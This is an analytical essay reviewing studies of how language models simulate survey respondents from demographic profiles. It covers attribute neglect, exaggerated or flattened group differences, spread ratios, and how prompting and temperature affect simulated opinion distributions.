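| Actual models | 18.8–24.7% | 7.8–10.0% |

The actual models' results are close to the second row. On a scale from 0 (errors add) to 1 (one error remains), the models score between 0.83 and 0.95 for pairs of attributes when each model's own random variation sets the endpoints. With three attributes, the error for some pair of them fitted best in 52 to 66% of cells, and the error for a single attribute fitted best in about a third.

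This is strong evidence that the errors don't add. It is weaker evidence that the models drop an attribute, and the algebra shows why. Let A be "Black" and B "Republican", and suppose the error for the pair exactly equals the error for A:

$$\hat p_{AB} - p_{AB} = \hat p_A - p_A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat p_{AB} - \hat p_A = p_{AB} - p_A$$

The second equation implies that adding "Republican" to the prompt changed the model's answer by exactly the real difference between Black Republicans and Black adults. Taken literally, a repeated error therefore means the model used the second attribute perfectly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos reply that the distinction hardly matters, because a single attribute's real shift is only about 4 to 9%, while the errors for pairs are 24 to 35%. But shifts this small relative to the errors also make it hard to tell from the comparison whether the model neglected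 an attribute or used it correctly.

Another complication is that much of the error has nothing to do with the group. GPT-4o-mini is already badly wrong about the "average American", and that general error carries over into every profile. Even the error for an unrelated attribute had a median cosine similarity of 0.84 with the pair's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single attribute. The sum also counts the general error twice. If people and model are both additive, the correct prediction is

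$$e_{AB} = e_A + e_B - e_{\text{pop}}$$

where $e_{\text{pop}}$ is the model's error for the whole population. Using this version hardly changed the scores, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

A more direct test uses only the model's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the comparison they had made for people, this time using GPT-4o-mini's shifts, meaning the change in its answer from "average American" to each profile. The sum came out best 9.3% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a perfectly additive model with the same random variation. The algebraic objection doesn't apply here, so I think they are right that GPT-4o-mini gives far too little weight to one of the two attributes. I am less sure that it ignores that attribute completely, because their cosine test can't distinguish complete neglect from very uneven weighting.

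### Which attribute the model neglects

A model that kept only the more important attribute would lose fairly little. For each pair, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the attribute whose error dominated also had the larger real shift. It did in 53.3 to 57.9% of cases, only slightly more than the 50.4 to 52.2% expected by chance.

Race and religion had the largest shortfalls. The models kept race 9.5 points less often than its real importance warranted and religion 5.0 points less often, while they kept gender 12.5 points too often. They kept race too rarely on all 15 survey topics, including racial issues. GPT-4o-mini kept the specific identities "Black", "Hispanic", "atheist" and "Jewish" 19 to 23 points too rarely and "White" 16 points too often.

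Most of this pattern would appear even if the model picked one attribute from each pair at random. If being Black matters more than the other attribute in 70% of pairs, and being White in 34%, random picks would keep each half the time, underrepresenting "Black" by 20 points and overrepresenting "White" by 16. There is also some sign that the model favors some kinds of attributes over others. Judged by GPT-4o-mini's own shifts, age prevailed in 63% of its pairings, race in 39% and religion in 35%. In either case, a simulation of elderly Black atheists is likely to lose the attributes that set them apart.

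Models don't always neglect race. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes of real participants in the American National Election Studies. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. With the full profile, Claude's Democratic share among Black voters in 2020 was within 1 point of the share they reported. Without race, it was 18.5 points too low. Claude evidently used race alongside the five other facts. Voting is a favourable case because its link with race is strong and much discussed, unlike the link between race and answers to most survey questions.

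### Prompts that don't help

Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the pair comparison with five models, simulating one person per call and using the probabilities of the answer letters where possible. One attribute's error still won in 75.3 to 83.4% of comparisons, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on asking for 1,000 people at once, which might encourage a model to simplify.

Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account barely changed its figure (79.4% before, 79.5% after), and neither did telling it to reason step by step (79.0%) make much difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with either prompt, as its figure rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and to 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning. Reversing the order of the attributes left the winning attribute unchanged in 88% of cells for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-2-9B.

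These checks used few models and mostly one or two surveys. They rule out the easy fixes for short demographic profiles, but not the interview-based personas that worked better in Park and colleagues' study. They also didn't test giving the model real survey figures for each attribute, which seems more promising given where the errors come from.

### Adding real results instead

For someone who needs an estimate, the most useful finding is that Rennard and Xypolopoulos got closer to the real answers for pairs of attributes by applying the additive rule to real single-attribute results than by using GPT-4o-mini. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 6.2% with the rule and 23.8% with the model.

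Applying the same rule to GPT-4o-mini's own single-attribute answers gave an error of 24.7%, slightly worse than asking about the pair directly. So the main problem is that the model is wrong about Black adults and about Republicans before it combines the two. Its average error for single attributes was 21.2%. Real single-attribute groups differ from the whole population by much less, from 3.9% on average for gender to 8.8% for religion, so using the national result for every group would have been far more accurate. Doudkin's comparison with national figures supports the same conclusion.

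Some of GPT-4o-mini's error comes from the set-up. The prompts didn't give the year, so the model could have been describing opinion in 2024, while the survey answers dated from 2017 to 2021. GPT-4o-mini also put 5.1% of people in the "refused" category, when 0.7% actually refused. Excluding refusals lowered its single-attribute error to 16.8%, still about twice the average shift for religion. GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same two surveys, but they combined in the same way.

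The additive rule's 6.2% error is low enough to need a closer look. Random halves of the same pair cells differed by 12.0%, which implies that noise alone would produce an error of about 6.0% in predictions scored against the full cell, so the rule apparently added almost no error of its own. One reason is that the single-attribute results included each cell's own members, so chance variation in their answers moved the prediction and the cell's result in the same direction.

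Rennard and Xypolopoulos removed this shared sampling noise by splitting the respondents at random. They calculated the single-attribute results from one half and compared the prediction with the pair's answers in the other. The average distance was 10.6%. Two halves of a cell differed by 13.4%, so even a perfect prediction would differ from one half by about 9.5%. Squared errors approximately add, so correcting for this noise leaves an error of roughly 5% for the additive rule. Part of that error is extra noise from calculating the single-attribute results from only half the survey. GPT-4o-mini's error, corrected in the same way, is still about 23%.

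However, the split leaves other members of the cell in the half used to make the prediction. Suppose a cell makes up 60% of one parent group and 5% of the other, and its opinion is 10 points higher than everyone else's answers would predict. Its members raise the parent results by 6 points and half a point, so the additive prediction misses by about 4 points. If all the cell's members were removed, it would miss by 10. An unobserved cell has no members in the survey to reduce the error in this way.

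Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether this overlap explained their finding that real groups are additive. Among cells with 100 to 199 respondents, the sum won 38.6, 37.9 and 40.6% of comparisons at low, medium and high overlap, so overlap made little difference to the direction of the shifts. Those figures don't show how large the prediction error would be for a fully held-out cell. I expect it to exceed 5%, but it would have to be several times that to match GPT-4o-mini's.

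Unlike simulation, the additive rule requires that enough real people in each parent group have already answered the question. If no survey has included the question, there are no single-attribute results to add.

### Whether rarer groups fare worse

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 language models' answers to 30 policy questions with those of 17,673 Americans in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. They report that the models perform substantially worse for groups with unusual combinations of identities, such as Black Republicans. Many people expect this result, because models are trained on less text about such groups and may rely on stereotypes instead.

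Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its evidence on rare groups is a table of results for one old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are some of the table's rows.

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) | Majority side correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
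| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The model's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans. It simulated Republicans poorly in general, although they aren't a rare group. Every other model that Shor and colleagues list also had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

The last column better supports their conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted the majority position among Black Republicans on only half the issues, no better than chance. But this measure depends on how evenly a group divides. A 27-point error can reverse the majority in a group that splits 60 to 40, but not in one that splits 90 to 10. With only 121 respondents, the survey can also show the wrong majority on a close question. If true support is 52%, that happens about a third of the time.

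Shor and colleagues attribute the errors to heavy reliance on party, which is consistent with a model giving the same answers for every Republican. Rennard and Xypolopoulos similarly found that, among single attributes, party was the most important for GPT-4o-mini on 12 of 15 topics. In real answers, religion mattered most in the majority of surveys. When attributes appeared in pairs, however, party had more influence than race and religion but less than age, education and income. Party may look more dominant in Shor and colleagues' study because all 30 questions concern policy.

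They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer for 200 respondents 100 times, shuffling the order of the attributes each time. Across the 100 runs, support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The standard deviation was 4 points on that question and about 2 on most others, so a typical change of order matters much less than that range suggests. But an analyst who tried many orders and kept the one that looked best could still change an estimate substantially.

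Rennard and Xypolopoulos reach the opposite conclusion about rarity. They measured how unusual a combination is by dividing its actual share of the population by the share expected if the attributes were unrelated. If 10% of adults were Black and 40% Republican, we would expect 4% to be both. An actual share of 0.56% would give a ratio of 0.14, the figure they report for their most unusual combinations, including Black Republicans and Republican atheists. These combinations had the highest raw errors, but after they subtracted the expected sampling noise, errors were marginally higher for common combinations.

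That subtraction overcorrects, especially in small cells. For Republican atheists, the raw error was 27.7% and the expected noise was 9.9%. Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtract one from the other to get 17.8%, which they describe as better than average. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives about 26%, slightly worse than the 23% for GPT-4o-mini's average pair. Their correction could therefore have hidden a modest penalty.

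They have a better argument that doesn't require subtraction. Among cells with at least 100 respondents, where noise is small, unusual combinations did not have significantly higher error than common ones. This is good evidence against a large penalty for combinations that are unusual but still well represented. The most unusual combinations mostly have fewer than 100 respondents and are excluded, so the analysis doesn't establish whether they carry a large penalty.

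When Qi and colleagues divided racial groups by gender, Claude's largest error rose from 5.1 to 13.9 points in the 2012 election and from 7.1 to 17.5 in 2016. Smaller groups produce larger errors by chance, so they shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times, which left the size of every subgroup and the error for every race unchanged. Claude's actual largest error was higher than chance would explain in 2012 and 2016 but not in 2020. Llama's was higher only in 2016.

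A model can pass this test even if race and gender don't interact, because shuffling removes every difference between men and women, including any general error about men. Both models made a large error of this kind, predicting too few Democratic votes from men in all three elections. The table compares several subgroup errors with the additive prediction, which is the error for the race plus the error for the gender or education group, minus the error for all voters. A negative figure means the model predicted too few Democratic votes.

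| Model and election | Subgroup | Respondents | Additive prediction (points) | Actual error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | White men | 1,205 | −11.0 | −13.9 |
| Llama, 2012 | Hispanic men | 266 | −12.9 | −15.4 |
| Llama, 2016 | Hispanic men | 80 | −21.7 | −21.2 |
| Llama, 2012 | Hispanic, high school or less | 208 | −11.9 | −21.6 |

The predictions are approximate because Qi and colleagues report the error for all voters from one run but the group errors from five. Separate errors about race and gender still explain most of the error for White men and Hispanic men. In the last row, about 10 points remain unexplained. That gap may be a real interaction, or it may look large partly because this subgroup was the worst of many.

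Hispanic men and Hispanic voters with little education were repeatedly the worst-simulated subgroups, in both models and in more than one election. Their simulated Democratic share was 15 to 22 points too low. Chance alone is unlikely to produce the same error in the same direction so often, but Qi and colleagues do not claim that their combined groups show anything beyond the effects of small samples. Hispanic men are also not a rare combination, so the finding is a reason for caution about particular groups rather than evidence that rarity itself causes errors.

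To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare unusual and common combinations that have the same number of respondents and are similarly far from the national average, using the same questions for both. They should score both by squared error minus sampling variance. *Necessary for What?* suggests that models' knowledge may be most limited for small groups and combinations, and it calls for larger or targeted samples to study them.

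More questions can partly make up for fewer respondents. Suppose the typical error is 10 points for common combinations and 13 for unusual ones. If errors follow a normal distribution, a study would need about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 300 respondents per cell, or about 320 questions with 30 respondents per cell. Questions in a survey are related, so the real numbers would be higher. But Rennard and Xypolopoulos already have well over a thousand questions, and reanalysing their small cells with squared errors would be an easy first step.

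### Telling an interaction from two added errors

Analysts who audit models for bias also confuse interactions with sums. In an example from *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. It therefore places Muslim women 5 points from Hindu men ($\sqrt{3^2+4^2}$), further than either difference alone. Many audits would report this as an intersectional bias, although the two effects have only added.

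Their alternative starts with a regression that gives every value of every attribute its own effect and includes no interactions. For each pair, they average the differences between the model's actual ratings and the regression's predictions, and use the size of this average to measure the interaction. To estimate how large it could become by chance, they keep each persona's predicted rating, randomly reverse the sign of the difference between its actual and predicted ratings, and repeat the whole calculation 2,000 times. This keeps the separate effects but cancels the interactions. A pair counts as an interaction only if the size of its average exceeds a threshold adjusted for testing hundreds of pairs at once.

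Rahul and colleagues checked the method on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 pairs and no interactions. The usual criterion, tested by shuffling identity labels, falsely detected interactions in an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, while their method did so in 0.09. When they added interactions of known size, their method detected 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual criterion, even after they had repaired its test for chance results. Their method is less reliable with ratings on four- or five-point scales, which are common in surveys, because rounding to whole points creates small interactions. It falsely detected at least one interaction in 20% of the rounded datasets.

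Thirteen open models rated the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian people, each with six attributes. On average, only 3.0% of attribute pairs showed an interaction, most often between gender identity and sexual orientation.

This means the ratings were nearly additive, which doesn't necessarily contradict Rennard and Xypolopoulos, because the two studies measure different things. Rahul and colleagues estimate each attribute's effect within a full six-attribute profile. If religion always has little influence on a model's ratings in such a profile, the regression estimates a small effect for religion and no interaction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure an attribute's effect when it appears alone and then check whether that effect remains when another attribute is added. A model can therefore pass the Indian audit and still make little use of an attribute that would affect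 its answers more if it appeared alone.

Rahul and colleagues had no human ratings, so their results don't show whether the interactions they found are realistic. For a survey simulation, an analyst could run the same audit on the simulated and the real answers and see whether the same pairs stand out. Sample size would again be the obstacle. Rahul and colleagues tested only pairs with at least 50 personas and had to leave out 47 combinations of caste and class. For one of the omitted combinations, they created four versions of the same invented person by changing only caste and class, and found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. An analyst can't change a real respondent's caste and class, so this method works only for simulated answers.

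*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares ratings from 23 open-weight models with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, with no profile or with a profile of one or two attributes. These are judgements about texts rather than survey opinions. Each text had only about six human ratings, so the figures for any one group on a single text are very noisy. Comparing the same model with and without a profile against the same human ratings removes some of that noise.

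For models trained to follow instructions, describing the rater as Black made the offensiveness ratings less like those of Black raters, lowering the match by 0.074 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Describing the rater as a woman lowered the match with women by 0.035, and describing her as a Black woman lowered the match with Black women by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. Adding the second attribute clearly worsened the match, but the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

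Profiles worsened the match mostly because the models exaggerated group differences. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. In models without instruction training, however, profiles improved the match on average for every racial and gender group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction training causes the harm, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that Llama 3.1 8B neglected race just as much before that training as after it.

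## Testing for stereotyping and for too little or too much disagreement

The exaggerated ratings in Occhipinti and colleagues' study misstate the difference between groups. A model can also produce too much or too little disagreement within a group, for example by giving the same answer for every Black Republican. Researchers often call both errors "flattening", but a model can make either one without the other, so a test needs a separate measure for each.

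### A ratio for each error

The gap ratio divides the simulated difference between two groups by the real one. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the real averages of groups A and B (or the real shares answering yes), and $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the simulated ones, then

$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{p_A - p_B}$$

A ratio of 1 means the simulated gap between the groups is the right size. If the ratio is above 1, the model exaggerates the difference, which is what people usually mean by stereotyping. If it is between 0 and 1, the model makes the groups too alike. If it is negative, the model reverses the direction of the difference.

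The spread ratio divides the simulated variance within a group by the real variance. On an ordered scale, variance is the average squared distance of the members' answers from the group's average. When the options have no order, as in a list of religions, analysts can use entropy instead:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group choosing option $i$. Entropy is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when all options are equally popular.

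Suppose a survey asks equal numbers of women and men to rate a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and a language model simulates both groups.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, real | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 3.2 | 1.46 |
| Men, real | 15% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 2.8 | 1.46 |
| Women, simulated | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 3.6 | 0.24 |
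| Men, simulated | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.4 | 0.24 |

The overall average is 3.0 in both the real and the simulated data, so a test of the national average would find no error at all. But the gap ratio is 1.2/0.4, or 3, and the spread ratio is 0.24/1.46, or 0.16. (With entropy the spread ratio would be 0.44, so a study has to state which measure it uses.)

Checking the spread of the whole sample isn't enough either. Total variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Here the real total is 1.46 + 0.04 = 1.50 and the simulated total is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. Gender accounts for 3% of the real variance and 60% of the simulated variance. If the gap between the simulated averages for women and men had been even larger, the simulated total could have matched the real one even though the variances within and between groups were both wrong.

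On a yes-or-no question, the spread ratio adds nothing for a single group, because the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share answering yes. If 70% of a group says yes and the model gives 90%, the spread ratio is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43, but that is only the 20-point error in another form. Testing spread separately requires questions with at least three options.

For a combined group, the gap ratio also depends on which parent group it is compared with. In the earlier example, 30% of Republicans and 70% of Black adults supported a policy. Suppose 45% of Black Republicans actually support it, but a model that is right about both parent groups estimates 30%. The gap ratio is 0/15, or zero, when measured against Republicans and 40/25, or 1.6, when measured against Black adults. One analyst could report this error as flattening and another as stereotyping, so analysts should report a combined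 group's gap from each of its parent groups.

Sampling noise makes real gaps look wider than they are, which lowers the gap ratio. Suppose the true gaps between Black Republicans and other Republicans are typically 10 points, but the survey has only thirty Black Republicans. Their share has a standard error of 9.1 points, so the observed gaps will typically be about 13.5 points ($\sqrt{10^2 + 9.1^2}$). A simulator with exactly the right gaps would then get a ratio of 0.74, and one that exaggerated every gap by 35% would look perfect. The analyst can correct for this by combining many questions:

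$$\text{gap ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } \hat d^{\,2}}{\text{average of } (d^2 - v)}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the simulated gap on a question, $d$ is the observed real gap, and $v$ is the sampling variance of $d$ (the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors). Squaring discards the direction of each gap, so the analyst should also report how often the model gets the direction right.

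A ratio can mislead when the real gap is close to zero. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, the gap ratio is about 1.5 for Black raters (0.080/0.052) and 13 for women (0.039/0.003), but subtracting the gaps instead of dividing them gives similar errors of 0.028 and 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reporting the difference next to the ratio avoids the problem.

### Gaps that are too wide

Pew's September 2026 experiment, which found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, used digital twins, simulations that each stand in for one particular real person. According to *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. Pew isn't a neutral party, since it interviews only real people and has ethical and scientific objections to replacing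 them with AI, but other researchers have found the same two distortions.

A model can understate disagreement within groups and exaggerate differences between them simply by giving every simulated person the most common answer in their group. If 55% of women and 45% of men support a policy, all simulated women will support it and all simulated men will oppose it. The spread within each group falls to zero, and the gap between women and men grows from 10 points to 100.

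Always picking the most common answer can also erase a gap. If 75% of women and 55% of men support the policy, the most common answer is yes in both groups, and the simulated gap is zero. The model will therefore exaggerate differences when the groups fall on opposite sides of an even split and remove them when both groups fall on the same side. An average gap ratio near 1 could hide both errors, which is a reason to look at each question separately.

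Shor and colleagues review several earlier findings that language models exaggerate gaps between groups. Models overstated partisans' ideological distance from each other and their certainty in their views. They also widened differences between men and women over the harms of misinformation, producing a divide that the public doesn't have. A user would easily believe such results because they match familiar stereotypes.

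The idea of measuring caricature comes from CoMPosT, a 2023 framework by Cheng and colleagues for simulations that answer in free text. As Shor and colleagues describe it, CoMPosT scores a simulation on individuation (how well it captures variation between individuals) and exaggeration (how much it amplifies certain traits). These measures are similar to the spread ratio and the gap ratio. But free text has no real percentage to divide by, so a high exaggeration score shows that the answers resemble a caricature, but not how many percentage points an estimate is off.

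In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues studied stereotypes by comparing how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

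The average distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a human baseline of about 0.32. That baseline compares people's ratings of different traits, so it presumably includes real differences between traits as well as sampling noise, and chance is unlikely to explain a distance even 1.5 times as large. The models also matched people's ratings less closely for some groups than for others. Arif Khan and colleagues set four-fifths as the lowest acceptable ratio of fidelity between groups, a threshold also used in American employment law. All five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

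These are ratings of the groups by both outsiders and members. The study is good evidence that models have a distorted picture of how people see marginalized groups. It is only indirect evidence about survey simulation, where the model has to predict group members' own opinions, such as what a Black transgender woman thinks about taxes.

### Gaps that are too narrow

Verasight's experiments found the opposite error for political parties, with simulated Democrats not far enough to the left and simulated Republicans not far enough to the right. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) drew 1,000 people from census records and gave each a party, an ideology, a past vote and other attitudes predicted from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions. The average error was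 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy. Errors of that size, moving the Democrats 13.8 points and the Republicans 11.7 points toward the middle, would shrink the gap from 80 points to 54.5, a gap ratio of 0.68.

Verasight's commercial interest is again a reason for caution. The study's design, rather than the language model, could also explain the moderate answers. Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to predict each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographics and location. If they drew these traits independently, as their description suggests, the traits will often clash. Among people whose age, race, education and neighbourhood make either party equally likely, this method would assign a Democratic vote in 2024 to about half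 of those labelled Republican. Moderate answers from GPT-5.4 would be appropriate for such people, but few of them exist.

This would also explain what Morris and colleagues call a paradoxical result. The simulated answers weren't pulled toward an even split for Black voters, young people or college graduates, although these groups also lean heavily Democratic. Their race, age and education came straight from census records, so they hadn't been scrambled. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models understate party differences, and better evidence that an analyst shouldn't invent party labels for simulated people one attribute at a time.

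*Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation* (Qin, Li and Cheng, 2026) summarises a test on 687 sociodemographic groups that gives better evidence of narrow gaps. Even with five attributes in the prompt, the simulated answers hardly differed between groups. The errors also varied by group and question, so no single social bias accounted for them.

The number of attributes in the prompt may partly reconcile this with the exaggerated gaps. A prompt that mentions only one attribute encourages the model to overemphasize it. When a prompt lists five, most may have little effect, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos's results on pairs of attributes suggest. An analyst simulating elderly Black atheists should expect the model to exaggerate some of their differences from other people and miss others.

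### How much simulated people disagree

The clearest example of too little disagreement comes from a question with an open numerical answer. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) that compared five language models with three American surveys about the economy. The models' average inflation forecast was within a percentage point of the human average. But between 44 and 70% of the human respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, while almost none of the simulated respondents did.

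Detailed profiles don't fully solve the problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built twins of real Americans from each person's answers to 500 questions, which had taken over two hours to collect. They ran 19 preregistered studies on the people and their twins, covering topics from politics to luxury goods. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 146 of them. (A later version of the study compares the twins to funhouse mirrors and lists stereotyping and insufficient individuation among their distortions.)

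We should expect part of this shortfall from a good predictor of individuals. If each twin gives the best guess for its person, the ratio of the guesses' standard deviation to that of the real answers equals the correlation between the two. The average correlation in the study was about 0.2, so ideal guesses would have only a fifth of the human standard deviation. The twins' answers could vary more if each were drawn at random from the range of answers that people with the same profile would give. In the ideal case, this would restore the full human spread, but the correlation with the real person's answers would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 (its square).

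The right method depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know which customers will like a product should use the method that best predicts each person's answer. Someone who wants to know how Black Republicans divide on a question should accept worse individual predictions to get a realistic distribution of answers. A study that scores only individual accuracy will favour the wrong method for this second purpose.

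Free-text answers also vary too little. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 human participants from 16 demographic identities. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, the models' answers covered a much narrower range of meaning than people's for nearly every group. The models' answers also often resembled those of outsiders imitating the group, particularly for non-binary people and people with disabilities.

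A similar comparison with outsiders could also be used to test closed questions. An analyst could ask members of a group for their opinions and ask non-members to guess them. If the simulated answers are consistently closer to the guesses than to the members' answers, the model has probably learned the group's reputation instead of its views. The test still needs real members, but the outsiders are easy to find.

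### Why some studies find too little spread and others too much

The result can reverse depending on how the analyst gets answers from the model. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, using 20 groups defined by race (White or non-white), gender and ideology. For each group and question, they asked the model to answer as one member 20 times, and separately asked it once for the percentage of the group that would give each answer.

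| | Answering as one member, 20 times | Asking for the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation compared with people's | 0.423 too small | 0.042 too large |
| Closer to people's average answer | 27% of cases | 73% of cases |
| Closer to people's whole distribution | 23% of cases | 77% of cases |

An evenly split yes-or-no question has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the answers count as 1 and 2, so a shortfall of 0.423 is very large. It arose mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. Using only three attributes per prompt, and the same prompt all 20 times for each group and question, made this more likely. Profiles that also varied in age, income and region would have added some disagreement.

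When a group was close to unanimous, repeated answers matched it better than asking the model for percentages, which it still spread over several options. This excess spread was greatest for liberals and smallest for very conservative people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* covers only one small model and groups large enough for the survey to measure well, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models or rarer groups. But the two methods give such different results that a study's finding of "too little" or "too much" disagreement means little unless the reader knows which one it used.

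Temperature matters as well when the model picks an answer. If the model's original probabilities are $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it picks option $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The table shows how often a model would answer yes at different temperatures, depending on how certain it was to begin with.

| Temperature | Model that gives "yes" 70% | Model that gives "yes" 99.9% |
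|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 70% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |

If the real group splits 60 to 40, a temperature of 2 happens to correct the less certain model, but it does almost nothing for a nearly certain one, such as Llama-3.3-70B in Lutz and colleagues' study. Temperature also can't change which answer is most likely. Since it applies the same formula to every question, a setting that gives the right spread on one question can give far too much on another. At a temperature of 0, which Peng and colleagues used for their best twins, all the disagreement must come from differences between the profiles.

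Answers can vary because of the order of the options rather than any simulated opinion. Shor and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to favour whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers randomized the order to remove this preference, the models' answers became close to uniformly random. Uniform answers have the highest entropy, so a spread test alone might make them look like strong disagreement among simulated people, even though they reflect no view. The spread ratio therefore needs to appear next to a measure of error in the distribution, such as total variation distance.

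The spread of simulated answers also depends on the type of question. A closed question offers a few answers, and the model can at least divide its probability among them. An open question has no such list, and the simulated respondents in Dalloul and Pfeifer's study gave nearly the same number when asked one about inflation. Before citing a result about spread, we should check that it comes from the same type of question as the estimate we need.

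### What the wrong spread does to an estimate

Many households expect inflation to be far higher or lower than the most common answer. A policymaker who saw only simulated forecasts would conclude that the public broadly agreed about future prices, and wouldn't know to reassure these households.

When simulated answers vary too little, the usual formula also gives margins of error that are too small. In the example with five answer options, the average for 100 real women would have a standard error of 0.12 points on the scale, compared with 0.05 for 100 simulated women.

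The damage is greater when a researcher uses simulated answers to plan a real survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups, the survey needs roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times \text{variance within each group}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

people in each group. With the simulated variance of 0.24 and gap of 1.2, that comes to about three women and three men. With the real variance of 1.46 and gap of 0.4, it takes about 143 of each. The exaggerated gap and the missing disagreement both push the number down, so a study planned this way would almost certainly miss the difference it was looking for.

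People who hold a minority view within their group are the most likely to be missing from simulated answers. In the example, 30% of the real women oppose the policy (an answer of 1 or 2), but none of the simulated women do. Outsiders already see some groups, such as Black Republicans, as uniform, and losing the dissenting members would confirm that impression. Morris and colleagues report a related loss from an earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Almost no simulated respondents answered "don't know" to a question about housing and zoning rules, and the simulated results put the wrong side in the lead.

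Thirty real respondents can't reliably reveal such a loss on a single question. If 5% of a group holds a view, there is a 21% chance that none of the thirty will express it, and the survey would then match a simulation that wrongly left it out. An analyst can pool many questions to see whether a model generally gives too little weight to unpopular answers. According to eWeek's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*, the Collective Intelligence Project is developing a public test of this kind, which checks whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion within a group, including dissenting views.

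Too much spread is also harmful because it makes a nearly unanimous group look divided, and a campaign might then spend money persuading people who already agree with it. Asking for percentages tends to produce too much spread, so a simulated 80 to 20 split is weak evidence that a group has a 20% minority.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Switching from individual answers to percentages has had the largest effect on spread so far. Adding instructions to the prompt has had a much smaller effect. Gong and colleagues reminded GPT-4o-mini that real distributions can be lopsided and can leave some options empty. The reminder had no significant effect on the spread and made the average answer slightly less accurate. Asking the model to explain its reasoning reduced the excess standard deviation by 0.013, but also made the average slightly less accurate.

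The errors were at least partly predictable when the model gave percentages. A regression that used only the group, the prompt and the wording of the question explained 69% of the variation in the spread error on questions left out of the fitting. An analyst could use such a regression to set aside the questions on which the model is likely to overstate disagreement. But the regression was fitted and tested on the same 20 groups, so the result doesn't show that the error can be predicted for a new group. The regression couldn't predict the errors at all when the model gave repeated individual answers instead.

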